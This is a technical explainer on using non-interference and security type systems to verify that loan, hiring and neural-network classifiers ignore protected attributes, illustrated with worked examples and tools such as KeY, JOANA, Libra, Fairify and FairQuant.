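# Non-interference and security type systems as proof that a classifier ignores protected attributes

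## What non-interference says and what fairness asks

A computer program satisfies non-interference when changing its secret input, while everything else stays the same, never changes what an outsider can observe. Security researchers use this property to state, precisely enough to prove, that a program does not leak secret input. More recently, computer scientists have applied it to automated decisions about people, treating a characteristic such as race, sex, age or religion as the secret input and the decision as the public output. A proof of non-interference then shows that changing only the characteristic never changes the decision.

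A characteristic that a decision is not supposed to turn on is a protected attribute. The program is a classifier: it takes facts about a person and returns one of a fixed set of decisions, for instance to grant a loan or to refuse it. As a function it looks like this:

d = f(g, u)

Here g is the protected attribute (or several together, such as race and sex), u is everything else the classifier reads about the person, and d is the decision. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, use nearly the same notation and add two simplifications. The first is that every input takes finitely many values, which is a mild restriction because a user can round continuous quantities to any precision. The second is that f is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same decision. A classifier that tosses a coin can be included by treating the toss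 as part of u, but this makes the test stricter. A program that approves one group on heads and another on tails fails the test, even though a fair coin gives both groups the same chance of approval.

### Where the property came from

Operating systems in the early 1970s could control who opened a file, but most did not try to control where its contents went afterwards. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) proposed labelling every file and variable and specifying which labels may flow into which. The labels form a lattice, a finite ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label at or above both. A value computed from two sources takes that label, so a figure computed from a medical record and a financial record may go only where both records may go.

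The simplest lattice has two labels, low and high. Information may move from low to high but never from high to low. For a classifier, g is high, while u and the decision are low. Any value computed even partly from g is also high and must not reach the decision.

Denning saw that the hard part is finding all the flows, because some occur even when the program assigns nothing. Suppose b starts at 1 and the program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b is still 1 at the end, an observer knows that a was not 0, although the program never changed b. Denning called this an implicit flow. In 1977, Dorothy and Peter Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* presented a checking procedure simple enough to build into most compilers of the time. It could prove that a program's non-confidential results do not depend on confidential input.

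Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced non-interference in 1982. They modelled a computer as a machine that changes state as users give it commands. Users with high clearance do not interfere with the others if nothing they do alters the others' outputs. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists the four stages Goguen and Meseguer proposed for security work: determine what a community needs, express the need as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the system meets the requirement. For a loan classifier, verification is a technical task that existing tools can often do, but most disputes over fairness are about what the community needs and how to express it as a formal requirement.

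For a program that takes its inputs once and returns one output, the definition comes down to a line. The function f satisfies non-interference if, for all values g₁ and g₂ of the protected attribute and for every u,

f(g₁, u) = f(g₂, u).

Because u is the same on both sides, the condition compares a person with a hypothetical double who has a different g but the same other inputs. It does not compare people whose other inputs differ.

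### The same formula with new labels

The line above is also a fairness condition, since it requires that two people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision. This is the exact form of individual fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow* (Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk, 2022) gave an early statement of the link. It wrote the security condition as p(h, l) = p(h′, l), with h secret and l public, then took h to be a protected attribute and called a program that meets the condition free of discrimination. It also described the result as counterfactual fairness, though that name usually refers to a causal definition, under which changing the attribute also changes whatever follows from it.

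The formula still applies when the secret is a protected attribute, but the reason for wanting it applies less well. In security, the outsider already knows the low inputs, so a program that acts on them leaks nothing new, even if they hint at the secret. In a loan decision, u may include a postcode that strongly suggests an applicant's race, and many people who object to discrimination also object to decisions based on the postcode. Non-interference permits such decisions because it only compares people with the same u.

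### Why one run is never enough

A loan program refuses a loan to an applicant in age group 7 with a credit score of 6. An auditor who sees only this run can't tell whether age mattered. If the program grants the loan to an applicant in age group 3 with the same score, the two runs together show that it violates non-interference, though neither run shows this alone.

Most software requirements are easier to audit than non-interference. An auditor can check a rule such as "never approve a score below 6" one run at a time, because a single run can violate it. Non-interference is a condition on sets of runs, which Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a hyperproperty. It is a relatively simple one, since two runs are always enough to show a violation.

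Records of real applicants seldom contain two people who match on everything except g, and such pairs become rarer as the classifier reads more inputs. An auditor who can run the program can create these pairs by submitting one application several times and changing only g. Any difference in the results shows that the program depends on g, but proving that it ignores g requires testing every possible u. With ten age groups and ten scores, that takes 100 runs, but with thirty inputs of ten values each, there are far too many combinations to run. Beckert and colleagues therefore use static analysis, which examines the code without running it and so can cover all inputs at once.

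### Three loan programs

Teuber and Beckert illustrate the property with three short programs, each of which takes an applicant's group and credit score and decides on a loan. Their example has ten groups, numbered here from 0 to 9 and read as ages in decades, and credit scores from 1 to 10.

| Program | Approves when | Scores at which the group changes the decision | Non-interference |
|---|---|---|---|
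| c1 | the group is anything but 0 | all ten | fails |
| c2 | the score is at least 8 | none | holds |
| c3 | the score is at least 8 (groups 6 to 9) or at least 6 (groups 0 to 5) | 6 and 7 | fails |

c1 ignores the score altogether, and two applicants from groups 0 and 1 are enough to refute it. c2 accepts the group as an input and never uses it; the theorem prover KeY, a tool for checking proofs about Java programs, can establish that it satisfies non-interference. c3 is the interesting one. At scores of 5 and below it refuses everybody, and from 8 upwards it approves everybody. Only at 6 and 7 do the older applicants lose out. Of the 450 comparisons one can make between two groups at the same score, 48 come out unequal, against 90 for c1, but non-interference has no room for degrees and both programs simply fail.

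c3 also contains an implicit flow of Denning's kind. It never copies the group into its answer, and both of its return statements mention only the score. The group decides which of the two runs. One can imagine a defence of this: a lender might want borrowers near retirement to be able to afford larger repayments, so as to finish in time. Teuber and Beckert offer that as an illustration only, without any claim that the practice would be lawful or right.

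### Other things independence might mean

Exact equality protects only people who are identical apart from g. The distance form of individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, extends the protection to people who are merely alike. Let x and y be two people, each with their own g and u, let m(x, y) measure how different they are for the purpose at hand, and let Δ measure how different their outcomes are. The condition is

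Δ(f(x), f(y)) ≤ m(x, y).

The distance form requires that people who are close under m get correspondingly close outcomes. If m puts people who differ only in g at distance 0, their outcomes must be the same, so any classifier that meets the distance form also meets the exact form. But a classifier can meet the exact form and fail the distance form. For example, c2 meets the exact form, but it refuses a score of 7 and approves a score of 8. Those two outcomes are 1 apart, so c2 fails under any m that places the two applicants less than 1 apart. Classifiers designed to meet the distance form therefore usually return a probability of acceptance, which can rise gradually. Whether a classifier meets the distance form depends on m, and the formula does not specify how to choose it.

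The remaining definitions concern groups of people, and need some probability. Write G and U for the protected attribute and the other inputs of a person drawn at random from the applicants, and D = f(G, U) for that person's decision. Demographic parity holds when each group receives each decision at the same rate:

Pr[D = d | G = g₁] = Pr[D = d | G = g₂], for every decision d and all groups g₁ and g₂.

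Statisticians would call this marginal independence of D and G. Someone who learns the decision, and nothing else, learns nothing about the person's group.

Conditional independence grants the observer more. It requires that the decision carry no information about g once u is known:

Pr[D = d | G = g, U = u] = Pr[D = d | U = u], for every combination of g and u that occurs.

For a deterministic classifier, conditional independence is almost the same as non-interference. If everyone with a given u gets the same decision, an observer who already knows u learns nothing more from the decision. The difference is that conditional independence covers only inputs that occur, while non-interference covers every possible input. Suppose no applicant in groups 6 to 9 has a score of 6 or 7. Then c3 satisfies conditional independence, because it treats no actual applicants unequally, but it still violates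 non-interference.

A proxy is an input or intermediate value that is strongly associated with the protected attribute G. If Z is a proxy, then Pr[Z = z | G = g] differs markedly from Pr[Z = z] for some z and g. A postcode in a segregated city is a common example. The threshold and the scale for this difference are choices, so being a proxy is a matter of degree, unlike violating non-interference.

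### Text, function and population

The claim that a classifier is independent of race may be about the program's text, the function the program computes, or the results of applying that function to a particular population. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and much confusion comes from treating a proof of one as a proof of another.

Non-interference is a claim about the function a program computes, unlike claims about the program's text, such as that the code never mentions g or that some set of checking rules accepts it. Jia (2025), in *Information Flow Type Systems*, calls non-interference an extensional property because it depends only on inputs and outputs, not on the internal workings. In her example, a program copies a secret into a public variable and overwrites that variable with 0 on the next line. The copying is careless, but the function reveals nothing about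 the secret.

In *Formally Verified Algorithmic Fairness using Information-Flow Tools*, Teuber and Beckert describe an invented hiring program that reads gender and race directly. It subtracts 360 from the score of applicants with one combination of the two, later subtracts 360 times the college rank from everyone of another gender, and then adds various amounts back. The program satisfies non-interference for college ranks and experience values from 1 to 5, even though it looks discriminatory, because the corrections cancel exactly and every branch returns experience × (college rank + experience). Like any proof about a function, a proof of this covers only a stated set of inputs, and the property fails on a wider range. With a college rank of 2 and an experience value of 18, for example, one gender ends up with a score of 0 and the other with 360, because the last correction applies only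 to negative scores.

Demographic parity compares outcome rates between groups across a population. The same paper describes a credit program that approves only loans of up to 5 units for one gender and only loans above 5 for the other. If both genders' requests are spread evenly from 1 to 10, the program approves half of each gender's applications, even though it makes opposite decisions for men and women at every amount.

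A classifier can also satisfy non-interference and still treat groups unequally, which is at least as common a worry. Suppose that half the applicants under sixty have a score of 8 or more, and a fifth of the older ones do. c2 then approves 50% of the younger group and 20% of the older, even though it satisfies non-interference. Teuber and Beckert prove that this cannot happen when G and U are independent. The rate at which group g₁ receives decision d is the sum of Pr[U = u | G = g₁] over all u for which f(g₁, u) = d. Non-interference lets us replace g₁ with g₂ inside f, and independence lets us do the same in the probabilities, so the sum equals the rate for g₂. Without independence we cannot make the second replacement, and independence is a strong assumption for real data on people.

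Whether an input is a proxy likewise depends on the population. Beckert and colleagues note that static analysis can detect discrimination through a proxy only if someone supplies the correlation, because the program does not contain it. The code of c2 is the same whether or not credit scores track age in a given town.

Four views of what independence from a protected attribute should mean build on these definitions. The first, from computer security, is that no information should flow from the attribute to the decision inside the program, and that a checker should enforce this on the code. The second is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, under a measure of similarity that somebody must state and defend. The third, the statistical view, is that decisions should carry no information about the attribute in the population where the classifier operates. The fourth, the causal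 view, is that a person's decision should be the same as it would have been if the attribute, and the other features it affects, had been different.

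## The case for restricting flow: security type systems

On the security view, using the attribute at all is wrong. If race or sex influenced a lender's decision, the applicant has a complaint regardless of the lender's approval rates, and the remedy is to stop the attribute from influencing the decision. Lawyers call this use of the attribute disparate treatment. They distinguish it from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others.

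The main attraction of this view is that an auditor can determine from the code alone whether g can change the decision, before the lender has decided any applications. The auditor needs no records of past applicants and no assumptions about who will apply. The answer holds for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the lender's files, so it still holds if the mix of applicants changes. A statistical audit has none of these advantages because it works from a sample of decisions.

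Statistics can also miss plain cases of disparate treatment. The credit program that makes opposite decisions for men and women has an adjustable threshold T, which Teuber and Beckert, in *Formally Verified Algorithmic Fairness using Information-Flow Tools*, vary from 0 to 10:

```
if gender = 0:  approve when amount <= T
otherwise:      approve when amount > 10 - T
```

The program approves each gender at exactly T of the ten possible loan amounts. If both genders' requests are spread evenly over those amounts, approval rates are equal at every setting of T. But gender changes the decision at all ten amounts when T = 5, the version described earlier, at four when T = 2, and at two when T = 9. Non-interference holds only at T = 0, where the program refuses everybody, and at T = 10, where it approves everybody.

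The overall approval rates in this example don't reveal the problem, but an auditor who broke them down by amount would spot it at once. With thirty inputs instead of one, the auditor would not know which breakdown to try, and most cells would hold too few applicants to compare.

### The typing rules

Programmers already rely on compilers to prove some things about code without running it. If x is a number and s is text, the compiler rejects a program that multiplies them. A security type system works the same way, with the labels "low" and "high" in place of "number" and "text".

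Denning's certification procedure of the 1970s was close to this, but it rested on informal arguments. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) recast the procedure as typing rules and proved that every program the rules accept satisfies non-interference. The notation below follows a later classroom version by Matt Fredrikson.

Every variable x has a fixed label Γ(x), which is either L (low) or H (high). The sign ⊑ means "at or below", so L ⊑ L, L ⊑ H and H ⊑ H are true, and H ⊑ L is false. The sign ⊔ gives the higher of two labels, so L ⊔ H = H. The checker also keeps a label called pc, short for "program counter". It starts low, but it is high in any part of the program that may or may not run depending on high data.

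| Piece of program | Rule |
|---|---|
| constant | its label is L |
| variable x | its label is Γ(x) |
| operation on e₁ and e₂ (a sum, a comparison and so on) | its label is label(e₁) ⊔ label(e₂) |
| assignment x := e | accept if label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(x) |
| sequence α; β | accept if α and β both pass |
| conditional: if Q then α else β | accept if α and β both pass with pc raised to pc ⊔ label(Q) |

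Loops follow the same rule as conditionals, except that a loop has only one body to check. After checking a conditional or a loop, the checker restores pc to its previous value.

The assignment rule is the main restriction on flow. Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Information Flow Types II* starts with a simpler version that compares only the label of e with the label of x. This stops a program from copying a high value into a low variable. But it allows "if x then y := 1 else y := 0", where x is high and y is low, because each assignment copies only a constant. By the end, y equals x. The pc label prevents this implicit flow. The test on x raises pc to H, so neither branch may assign to y.

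Volpano and colleagues assigned a type to each command instead of using a pc label, with the same effect. A command is high only if every assignment inside it goes to a high variable, and if a test is high, both of its branches must be high commands.

An auditor only has to choose the labels that define the audit, which are high for g and low for u and the decision. For the other variables, Volpano and colleagues point to a standard technique called type inference. The checker treats each missing label as an unknown, collects the inequalities that the rules impose, and looks for labels that satisfy them all.

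### Typing c2 and c3

The small language the rules cover has no return statement, so we treat each return in the loan programs as an assignment to a low variable d. The group is labeled high and the score is labeled low.

The program c2, which approves scores of 8 and above, becomes d := (score ≥ 8). The checker goes through it in four steps:

1. score is a low variable, so its label is L.
2. 8 is a constant, so its label is L.
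3. The comparison score ≥ 8 gets L ⊔ L = L.
4. For the assignment, L ⊔ pc = L ⊔ L = L, and L ⊑ Γ(d) because d is low. The rule accepts it.

That completes the proof. Testing c2 on every input takes 100 runs. With a million possible scores, testing would take ten million runs, but the typing proof would still have four steps.

c3 sets a different threshold for each age range. With d in place of the return statements, Teuber and Beckert's program becomes:

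```
1  inputs: group (high), score (low)
2  if group >= 6 then
3      d := (score >= 8)
4  else
5      d := (score >= 6)
```

Line 2 compares a high variable with a constant, so the checker gives the comparison the level H ⊔ L = H and raises pc to H for both branches. On line 3 the expression score >= 8 is low, as it was in c2. But the assignment rule now requires L ⊔ H ⊑ L, which is false, so the checker rejects the program there. Line 5 would fail for the same reason. Line 3 is the whole body of c2, and it fails here only because the applicant's age decides whether it runs.

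c1, which approves every group but 0, fails without any help from pc, since it returns a comparison that contains the group.

A programmer can't get around the rules with an extra variable. Suppose c3 first set older := (group ≥ 6) and then tested older. The checker rejects the assignment if older is low, and if older is high, the test raises pc just as before.

### Why a pass can be trusted

The soundness theorem covers any two runs of a program that the rules accept, provided both start with the same values in every low variable. If both runs finish, they end with the same values in every low variable, whatever values the high variables had at the start. For a classifier, the low variables include u at the start and d at the end, so this property is non-interference.

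The proof needs two lemmas, one about reading variables and one about writing them. The *simple security* lemma is that an expression with label L contains no high variables. This follows from the operation rule, under which a single high operand makes the whole expression high. The *confinement* lemma is that code that type-checks while pc is high never assigns to a low variable. This follows from the assignment rule, because H ⊔ label(e) is always H.

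We can compare the two runs step by step, starting with a single assignment. If its target is low, e must be low too. By simple security, e reads only low variables, and the runs agree on those, so both runs store the same value. If the target is high, the runs may store different values, but no low variable changes.

If a conditional's test is low, it evaluates to the same value in both runs, so they take the same branch and the argument continues within that branch. If the test is high, the runs may take different branches. By confinement, neither branch assigns to a low variable, so the runs still agree on all low variables after the conditional.

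As Fredrikson explains, loops are the reason the proof uses induction on the number of steps in a run rather than on the size of the program. After one pass through a loop, the same loop is still left to run, so the remaining program is no shorter. But a run that finishes has a finite number of steps, and each pass leaves fewer of them.

Other researchers had tried to prove Denning's method sound before 1996. They imagined a machine that attaches a label to every value and updates the labels as it runs, and showed that the checker is consistent with the machine. Volpano and colleagues objected that the machine updates its labels by Denning's own rules, so the proof assumes those rules are right. They stated their own theorem only in terms of the ordinary behaviour of programs. *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (Snelting and Wasserrab, 2008) later gave a computer-checked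 proof of the result for a simple language with loops.

The condition that both runs finish matters for fairness. Suppose a program loops forever when the group is 6 or more, and otherwise behaves like c2. The loop assigns nothing to d, so the rules accept the program, yet applicants over sixty never get an answer. An auditor has to show separately that the program always finishes.

### Harmless programs that fail

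Soundness runs in one direction only. Whatever the rules accept satisfies non-interference, but the rules also reject some programs that satisfy it.

If line 5 of c3 also required a score of 8, the program would still test the applicant's group but would do the same thing in both branches. It would then compute the same function as c2 and satisfy non-interference. The checker would still reject it at line 3, because pc is high there. Fredrikson gives a minimal version of the example, `if x = 0 then y := 1 else y := 1`.

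Expressions can also cause false alarms. The sum x + (−x) is always 0, but Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Information Flow Types I* treats it as high whenever x is high. A program that sets d to the group and then immediately overwrites it with the right answer also fails to type-check. In both cases the rules track where values come from without computing them, while non-interference depends only on the values.

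How much this matters depends on who wrote the program. Fredrikson advises writing code that passes the type checker by not branching on high data unnecessarily. This is easy for a lender building a new system, and a program that never tests for race is also easier to defend to a regulator than one that tests for race and ignores the result. The advice is less useful for old code. In the invented hiring program whose unexplained corrections of 360 cancel out, nobody can safely remove the tests on gender and race without first understanding what they do.

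One might hope to avoid false alarms by tracking labels while the program runs, since only one branch runs at a time. This misses real flows. A short program in Jia's lecture notes shows how. Here it is with an applicant's age as the secret:

```
y := true;  z := true
if older then y := false
if y then z := false
output z
```

Suppose a monitor raises a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it under a high test. For a younger applicant, the first conditional does nothing, so y stays low and the monitor allows z to be set to false. For an older applicant, y becomes high and false, so the second conditional does nothing and z stays low. The monitor flags neither run, yet z always equals older. The typing rules reject this program because they check every branch, even those a particular run doesn't take. They reject y := false if y is low, and z := false if y is high.

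### Two runs in one proof

A more precise method works from the definition of non-interference, which compares two runs of a program. Most proof tools deal with one run at a time, so Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, combine the two runs into one, an approach they first presented in 2004. Their method joins the program P to a copy P′, in which every variable has a new name, and runs one after the other as a single program. Non-interference of P then becomes a claim about one run of the combined program, that if the low inputs of P and P′ are equal at the start, their low outputs are equal at the end.

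The typing rules reject the version of c3 that requires a score of at least 8 in both branches, but a proof using the combined program succeeds. The combined program has inputs group, score, group′ and score′, and the proof may assume that score = score′. There are four cases, depending on whether group and group′ are each 6 or more. In all four, d is the result of "score ≥ 8" and d′ is the result of "score′ ≥ 8", so the two are equal.

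With the original c3, the proof fails when group is 6 or more and group′ is less than 6. In that case d requires a score of at least 8 and d′ requires at least 6, so a score of 6 or 7 leads to different decisions. The failed proof therefore yields a pair of applicants whom the program treats differently, for instance one from group 7 and one from group 3, both with a score of 6. An auditor can show that pair to the lender, whereas a type error gives only a line number, and that line may be harmless.

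Self-composition takes more effort than typing. In principle, it can prove non-interference for every program that has the property, but no algorithm can always find the proof, according to *Secure information flow by self composition*, Reid's (2019) reading notes on the 2004 paper. It is also not obvious how to check a large program piece by piece and combine the results, as the typing rules do.

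KeY, the theorem prover for Java that can verify c2, takes a similar approach. It runs the program on symbols instead of actual values, splits the proof at each branch, and compares two such runs. The user states the claim in a comment above the code. In Teuber and Beckert's slides, the comment for a loan program is "determines \result \by score", meaning that applicants with equal scores must get equal results. Another line, "requires age < 6", limits the claim to age groups below 6. c3 satisfies the limited claim because everyone in those groups faces the same threshold.

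KeY automates part of the proof, but a person may have to supply the rest, which for a loop usually means finding a statement that stays true on every pass. KeY can handle code that neither the typing rules nor a human reader can. Teuber and Beckert report that it can prove non-interference for the hiring program with the 360s, over the range of inputs where the corrections cancel.

### Dependence graphs and the German wage tax

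JOANA, an automatic tool for Java, lies between the typing rules and a theorem prover. It builds a graph whose nodes are the program's statements. An edge runs from one statement to another if the second uses a value that the first computed, or if the first determines whether the second runs. If no path leads from the protected attribute to the decision, the program satisfies non-interference.

A path does not prove that the group affects the output, since the graph also leaves out values. But the graph is more precise than fixed labels in one respect, because it tracks the order of statements. If a program copies the group into d and then overwrites d, the graph has no edge from the copy to the output, because the copied value never reaches the output.

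| Program | Typing rules | Dependence graph | Self-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2 | accept | accept | accept |
| d := group, then d := (score ≥ 8) | reject (false alarm) | accept | accept |
| c3 with a threshold of 8 in both branches | reject (false alarm) | reject (false alarm) | accept |
| c3 | reject | reject | reject, with two applicants as evidence |

The methods can also work together. JOANA finds the suspicious paths, and KeY then tries to prove that no information about the attribute can flow along them, so the theorem prover has much less to do.

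Teuber and Beckert tried JOANA on a program that calculates German wage tax, which affects nearly everyone with a job in Germany. Employers must deduct the tax before they pay a salary, and an error can leave an employee short for more than a year, or for good if the employee never files a tax return. The government publishes the calculation as 26 pages of flowcharts and as a Java program of about 1,500 lines, with 35 inputs, 17 outputs and 26 methods. The methods all work on the same global variables and reuse many intermediate results.

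One of the inputs is the employee's religious affiliation, which the program needs because it also calculates Germany's church tax. Teuber and Beckert asked whether religion could also affect the ordinary wage tax, perhaps through a programming error. This is a reasonable worry with so many shared variables. Testing could not rule it out, because 21 of the inputs can be any integer, and even a thousand values for each would give 10⁶³ combinations. JOANA automatically analysed the versions from 2015 to 2023 and found no flow from religion to the wage tax in any of them.

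This is good evidence that the method works on real software. The obvious way to protect employees, deleting religion from the inputs, fails here because the church tax depends on it. The proof guarantees that religion has no effect on one output while the program still uses it for another.

The result covers only one protected attribute and the published Java code, not the payroll software that other firms may have written from the flowcharts. The wage tax was also a favourable case, because officials designed the calculation so that religion should make no difference to it, and the only question was whether the programmers had made a mistake. A lender's scoring system may not have been designed to ignore protected attributes. Teuber and Beckert note that JOANA can handle Java systems of up to 100,000 lines.

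### Trees and neural networks

A person wrote every program discussed so far. In many classifiers, though, a machine learning algorithm picks the thresholds and weights to fit past data. It is easy to assign security types to some of these classifiers.

A learned number is labeled low because it is a constant. Teuber and Beckert's hiring program approves anyone whose score exceeds a threshold T. Its proof of non-interference holds for every value of T, so a learning algorithm can choose any T, and even retrain it every month, without anyone redoing the proof. T stays low even if the algorithm used the gender of past applicants to choose it, because non-interference is about the current applicant.

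In code, a decision tree is a set of nested conditionals, each comparing one input with a learned threshold, with a decision at each leaf. If a test reads g, pc is high for everything below it, so every leaf there fails the type check. A tree therefore passes exactly when none of its tests reads g, which a checker can establish in one pass.

For a single tree an exact check is also within reach. Each leaf covers some range of g and some range of u. Non-interference fails exactly when two leaves give different decisions and their ranges of u overlap, because any u in the overlap gets one decision or the other depending on g. c3 is a tree with four leaves:

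| Leaf | Group | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 9 | 8 to 10 | approve |
| B | 6 to 9 | 1 to 7 | refuse |
| C | 0 to 5 | 6 to 10 | approve |
| D | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 | refuse |

Of the four pairs with different decisions, only B and C overlap, at scores 6 and 7. A tree with a thousand leaves has about half a million pairs of leaves, which a computer can check quickly. The method is harder to apply to a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, because the decision depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. The typing rules still apply, but they label the whole vote high if even one tree tests g.

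Linear classifiers add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Teuber and Beckert trained two of them on invented car-insurance data to decide who should pay a higher premium. One raises the premium when 188 × engine ≥ 1049, and the rules accept it if engine power is labelled low. The other raises it when −749 × gender + 248 × engine ≥ 1121. Gender is labelled high, so the sum is high too, and the rules reject the classifier. Gender does affect the decision, since the premium goes up at an engine power of about 4.5 for one gender and 7.5 for the other. Teuber and Beckert nonetheless argue, on causal grounds, that the classifier that uses gender is the fairer of the two.

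A neural network is many such sums in layers. In a dense network, every neuron in the first layer takes in every input. Neuron j computes

hⱼ = σ(bⱼ + vⱼ·g + wⱼ₁·u₁ + … + wⱼₙ·uₙ),

where σ is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0, and b, v and w are constants from training. By the operation rule, a sum with one high term is high. So every neuron in the first layer is high, and so is every neuron in the next layer, which takes its inputs from the first. The output is high too. None of this depends on the weights. Read literally, the rules give the product 0 × g a high label, so they would reject even a network whose weights from g are all zero.

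The obvious fix is to delete every term whose weight is exactly zero before checking. A network then passes if no chain of non-zero weights connects g to the output, so for a dense network, type checking only tests whether g is disconnected. The simplest way to meet this condition is for every vⱼ to be zero, which makes the network behave as if it never received g. Training hardly ever produces weights of exactly zero by itself, so in practice a network passes because someone removed the attribute. Whether that is enough to make the network fair is a separate dispute.

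The rules also reject networks in which g is connected but makes no difference. Take a single neuron with one other input u, where g and u are each 0 or 1, and let it approve when

10u + g − 5 > 0.

With u = 0 the total is −5 or −4, and the neuron refuses. With u = 1 it is 5 or 6, and the neuron approves. The attribute shifts the total by 1 but never changes the decision, so non-interference holds. Because g has a weight of 1, the typing rules still reject the neuron, and a dependence graph contains a path from g to the decision. To accept this neuron, a checker has to calculate how far g can move the total, a kind of calculation that neural-network verifiers perform. In 2023, Teuber and Beckert knew of no information-flow tools for machine-learning systems.

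## Proving the same property of trained neural networks

The typing rules reject every network in which a chain of non-zero weights connects g to the output. Whether g ever changes the decision depends on the function the network computes, and a checker can treat that as a search:

find u, g₁ and g₂ such that f(g₁, u) ≠ f(g₂, u).

This is self-composition applied to a network. One such pair refutes non-interference, and a proof that no pair exists establishes it.

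Most network verifiers prove a different property, robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change its class. Non-interference must hold for every u. A robustness verifier can't prove this by treating all applicants as one large neighbourhood, because it would then have to prove that they all get the same decision, which is false for any useful classifier.

### A network with two hidden neurons

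*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small network that makes hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, a gender g (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience y from 0 to 5. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0.

h₁ = ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2y)
h₂ = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4y)
o = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The network's decision is to hire when o is above 0. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, which gives 30 pairs of a woman and a man to compare.

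A neuron is on when the sum inside it is positive, and otherwise off. h₁ is on for everyone. h₂ is on for some applicants and off for others, which leaves two formulas for the output:

h₂ off: o = 0.4s + 0.1g + 0.24y
h₂ on: o = 0.6s − 0.6g − 0.16y

The first is always positive, so the network outputs "hire" for everyone for whom h₂ is off. In the second, being a man lowers the value as much as losing a point of interview score.

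| Interview score | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | with 0 to 3 years of experience | none |
| 2 | all | with 0 to 3 years of experience |
| 3 to 5 | all | all |

Six of the 30 pairs get different decisions, and each time the network hires the woman and rejects the man.

One of the six depends on a tie. In exact arithmetic, a man with a score of 1 and no experience gets an o of 0, so the network rejects him. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, rounding makes his o about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the network hires him. Proofs about networks often assume exact arithmetic, and such a proof can be wrong about the running program in borderline cases like this one.

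This network was easy to verify because only one neuron could be either on or off. With n such neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about a trillion for 40 neurons.

### Cutting the input space into boxes

Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula. A checker can work backwards from each class to the regions of inputs that produce it, and compare those regions as it compares the leaves of a decision tree. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), Urban, Christakis and colleagues start from this method and try to avoid checking most of the 2ⁿ on/off combinations of n neurons.

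Their tool, Libra, first runs a fast forward pass over a box of inputs to find the neurons that are always on or always off inside it. If too many neurons are unsettled, Libra cuts the box in two and tries again. It never cuts along g, so each applicant stays in the same box as their doubles. The slower backward analysis runs only on boxes with few unsettled neurons. Libra sets aside any box that still has too many unsettled neurons at the minimum size.

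Libra may prove the property for only some inputs. In one example, a network with four hidden neurons takes an applicant's age and the amount requested, scaled from 0 to 1. Libra proves that age makes no difference for amounts up to 0.5. It finds that age matters for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, and it excludes amounts above 0.75.

Urban and colleagues tested Libra on networks that predict income from US census records. Libra covered the whole input space in 56 minutes for a network with ten hidden neurons, but only 37% in eleven and a half hours for one with 40. But it took only about seven minutes on a network with 1,280 hidden neurons when the analysis was limited to white, single, blue-collar workers in the private sector, aged up to 53. They conclude that the size of the input space under analysis matters more than the size of the network.

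### Twenty-five networks and no proof

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) searches with a constraint solver, a program that takes a set of formulas and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. The formulas describe two copies of the network and require one output to be above 0 and the other below it. (They would miss the tie in the hiring network.) When Biswas and Rajan ran the solver on whole networks with a limit of 30 hours, it settled only one of their 25.

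Fairify divides the input space into boxes and simplifies the network for each box. A neuron that is off throughout a box contributes nothing there, so Fairify can delete it without changing any decision. If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes neurons that stayed off on 1,000 simulated inputs and that seem unimportant. This may change the network's outputs, so any proof covers only the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original.

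Sixteen of the 25 networks come from Kaggle, a site where people share data and models, and the rest come from earlier research. They have about 10 to 300 hidden neurons. Eight predict whether a bank's clients will take out a term deposit, five rate borrowers in a German credit dataset, and twelve predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000.

With half an hour for each network, Fairify found violating pairs in 19, left six undecided and proved none fair. Biswas and Rajan describe the 19 as "verified", meaning only that the tool reached an answer.

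Other papers have since repeated the count of 19, 6 and 0, but a second Fairify run in the same paper, with an hour per network and smaller boxes, found violations in three of the six undecided networks. Kim and colleagues later found violating pairs in all 25 networks, though they tested age instead of sex on the German data and gender instead of race on the census data.

A single pair of inputs is enough to show that a network violates the property, even though the pair may be unlikely to occur. In one census network, Fairify found two 89-year-olds who both work 59 hours a week and differ only in race, yet get different predictions. An auditor would want to know how much of the input space has this problem before rejecting a network on such evidence.

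### Measuring the fair share

FairQuant, Kim and colleagues' tool, bounds the output o over a box of inputs, once for each value of g. If both ranges lie above 0, or both below, everyone in the box gets the same decision for either value of g. If one lies above 0 and the other below, changing g reverses everyone's decision. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the box in two along the input with the most influence on o and repeats the analysis on each half.

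In the hiring network, one box contains everyone with an interview score of 4 or 5. For men in this box, h₁ is at least 8.5 and h₂ is at most 1.9. Combining these bounds directly gives a lower bound on o of 0.2 × 8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2, which is too low to prove that o is always positive. But no man has both values, because the lowest h₁ requires no experience and the highest h₂ requires five years of it. FairQuant avoids this problem by carrying formulas in s and y through the network and substituting numbers only at the end. The resulting range for o is 1.0 to 2.36 for men and 1.49 to 2.65 for women. Both ranges lie above 0, so this one calculation proves 12 of the 30 pairs fair.

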